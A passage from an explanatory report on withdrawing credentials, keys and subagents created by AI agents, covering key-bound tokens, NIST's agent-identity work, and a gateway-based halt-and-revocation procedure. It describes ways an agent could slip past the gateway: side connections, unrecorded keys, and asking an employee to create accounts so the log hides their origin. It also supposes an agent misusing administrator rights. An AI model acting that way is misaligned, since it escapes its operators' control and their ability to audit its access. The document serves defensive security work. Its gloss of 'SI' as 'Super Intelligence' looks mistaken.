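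RFC 9449 defines a way to tie a token to a secret key held by the program that uses it. If an agent pastes such a token into a chat message without the key, people who read the message can't use the token. The agent still has the key, so tying the token to a key doesn't take back the agent's own access. Lane adds that hostile code running inside the program can use the key without copying it.

Shared security signals, described earlier, can also report that someone has withdrawn an agent's access. Germany has chosen these signals for a planned IT infrastructure spanning its 16 states. Lane considers the choice sound but unproven, and notes that the public plans don't explain what happens to work already under way when someone withdraws a permission. This gap would affect an agent's nightly database job.

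NIST has started work on agents' identities but is still deciding what to do. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026) set out a possible project. In the draft, NIST asks how organisations should identify and control agents that act with little human supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports that the draft received more than 600 formal responses.

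By November, NIST had published a summary of the responses and was still accepting comments, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", NIST's current term for AI.) NIST had not yet drafted a project description, so companies deploying agents now have to act before its guidance arrives.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's 35-second halt | In use for OpenAI's research jobs |
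| Token exchange and tokens tied to a key | Published standards, which each service has to adopt |
| Shared security signals | Published specifications, which both organisations have to adopt |
| Microsoft's tool for finding copied secrets | Announced in March as part of Security Copilot |
| Global Token Revocation, for ending a user's access to an application | Proposed, in a draft from February |
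| NIST's project on agents' identities | Proposed |
| One command to withdraw everything an agent created at several providers | Not covered by any of these standards |

### A recovery procedure for agents

Until a common standard exists, a company has to build its own way of withdrawing what an agent creates. Most of the work comes before deployment:

1. Give each run of the agent its own identity, with a token that expires when the job should be finished. Don't lend it an employee's account.
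2. Make the agent request every account, key, grant and subagent through a single gateway. The gateway records which run made the request, sets an expiry date and enforces a limit on the total.
3. Keep passwords and keys behind the gateway, so that the agent can use them without reading them.
4. Require an employee's approval before the agent gives an outside firm access. Agree with the firm how it will stop its subagents and whom to call at night.
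5. Store the logs where the agent can't change them, and save an inventory of existing accounts, keys and grants.
6. Rehearse the halt and the revocation, using the test of session delays described earlier. Piszczek's version also checks for open connections, waiting jobs and credentials that the original one created, and includes faults such as a lost revocation message or a server that restarts partway through.

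When something goes wrong, speed matters more than a complete explanation:

1. Halt the agent and every subagent the company runs, and cancel any jobs they have waiting.
2. Stop the gateway from accepting requests from that run.
3. Revoke the starting credential and any others that can create or read credentials. As Trivy's experience suggests, issuing replacements before this is finished could expose them too.
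4. Disable everything else the run created, and tell the outside firms to halt their subagents.

The engineer on duty should have the authority to take the first two steps without asking a manager. An agent that makes one call every two seconds would make 300 more during a ten-minute wait for approval. Halting an agent unnecessarily may delay a project or leave a job half finished, but most companies can accept that more easily than having to find three more credentials.

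The company can take more time over the rest:

1. Compare the gateway's record with each provider's log and with the earlier inventory. If AWS has a new key that the gateway didn't record, the agent may have had another way to create keys.
2. Test every credential the run used or created, and keep testing until the longest delay found in the rehearsal has passed.
3. Search files, messages and code for copied secrets. Replace every secret the agent could have read, even if the search finds no copies.
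4. Ask each outside firm what it stopped, deleted and kept. Record anything it can't confirm as a remaining risk.
5. Permanently delete what the company doesn't need, after saving the evidence.
6. Give the agent a new identity before restarting it, so that any use of the old one sets off an alarm.

### Whether full recovery is possible

A company can take back all the access it gave an agent if the agent could use and share that access only through a gateway the company controls. The gateway then works like the revocable forwarder in the previous section, so closing it also cuts off subagents the company doesn't know about.

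This works only if the agent can never see or create a usable secret, and outside firms also go through the gateway. The gateway must be secure, quick to close, and able to end open sessions. A company can check some of this before deployment by listing every right the agent could gain from its current permissions, as in the cautious calculation described earlier.

These conditions are realistic for an agent with a narrow job. For example, an agent that only answers customers' questions and looks up their orders needs no permission to create accounts, and it can send every order lookup through the gateway. If the company closes the gateway, the agent has no access left to pass on.

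These conditions are much harder to meet for an agent that manages servers or writes software. It has to run programs, often with internet access, and one of those programs might connect to a service without going through the gateway. Some suppliers accept only permanent keys. The agent could also ask an employee to create an account for a subagent, and the log would name the employee as the account's creator. A company that has allowed any of these routes can't rely on the gateway alone to find all the authority the agent has passed on.

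Revocation can't take back data that an outside firm has already copied. As Lane points out, it also can't unsend an email or return a payment. The company can only prevent such harm beforehand, for example by holding payments for an hour or requiring a person to approve them.

The case for full recovery is convincing for access that stays behind a gateway, but not for data the agent has sent elsewhere. An agent with administrator rights over a whole directory or cloud account is more like a human intruder with the same rights. If it misuses them, the company should treat everything those rights could reach as compromised, and may have to rebuild.

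A company can test its procedure much as it would test a search with planted accounts. In a copy of the company's systems, an agent creates 200 accounts, keys and grants, and a separate team tries to remove them all. If the team missed 1.5% of items on average, and each miss were independent, it would have only about a 5% chance of finding all 200. A perfect result is good evidence that the miss rate is below 1.5%. Even at that rate, the team could miss 15 of the credentials if an agent created 1,000 in real use.
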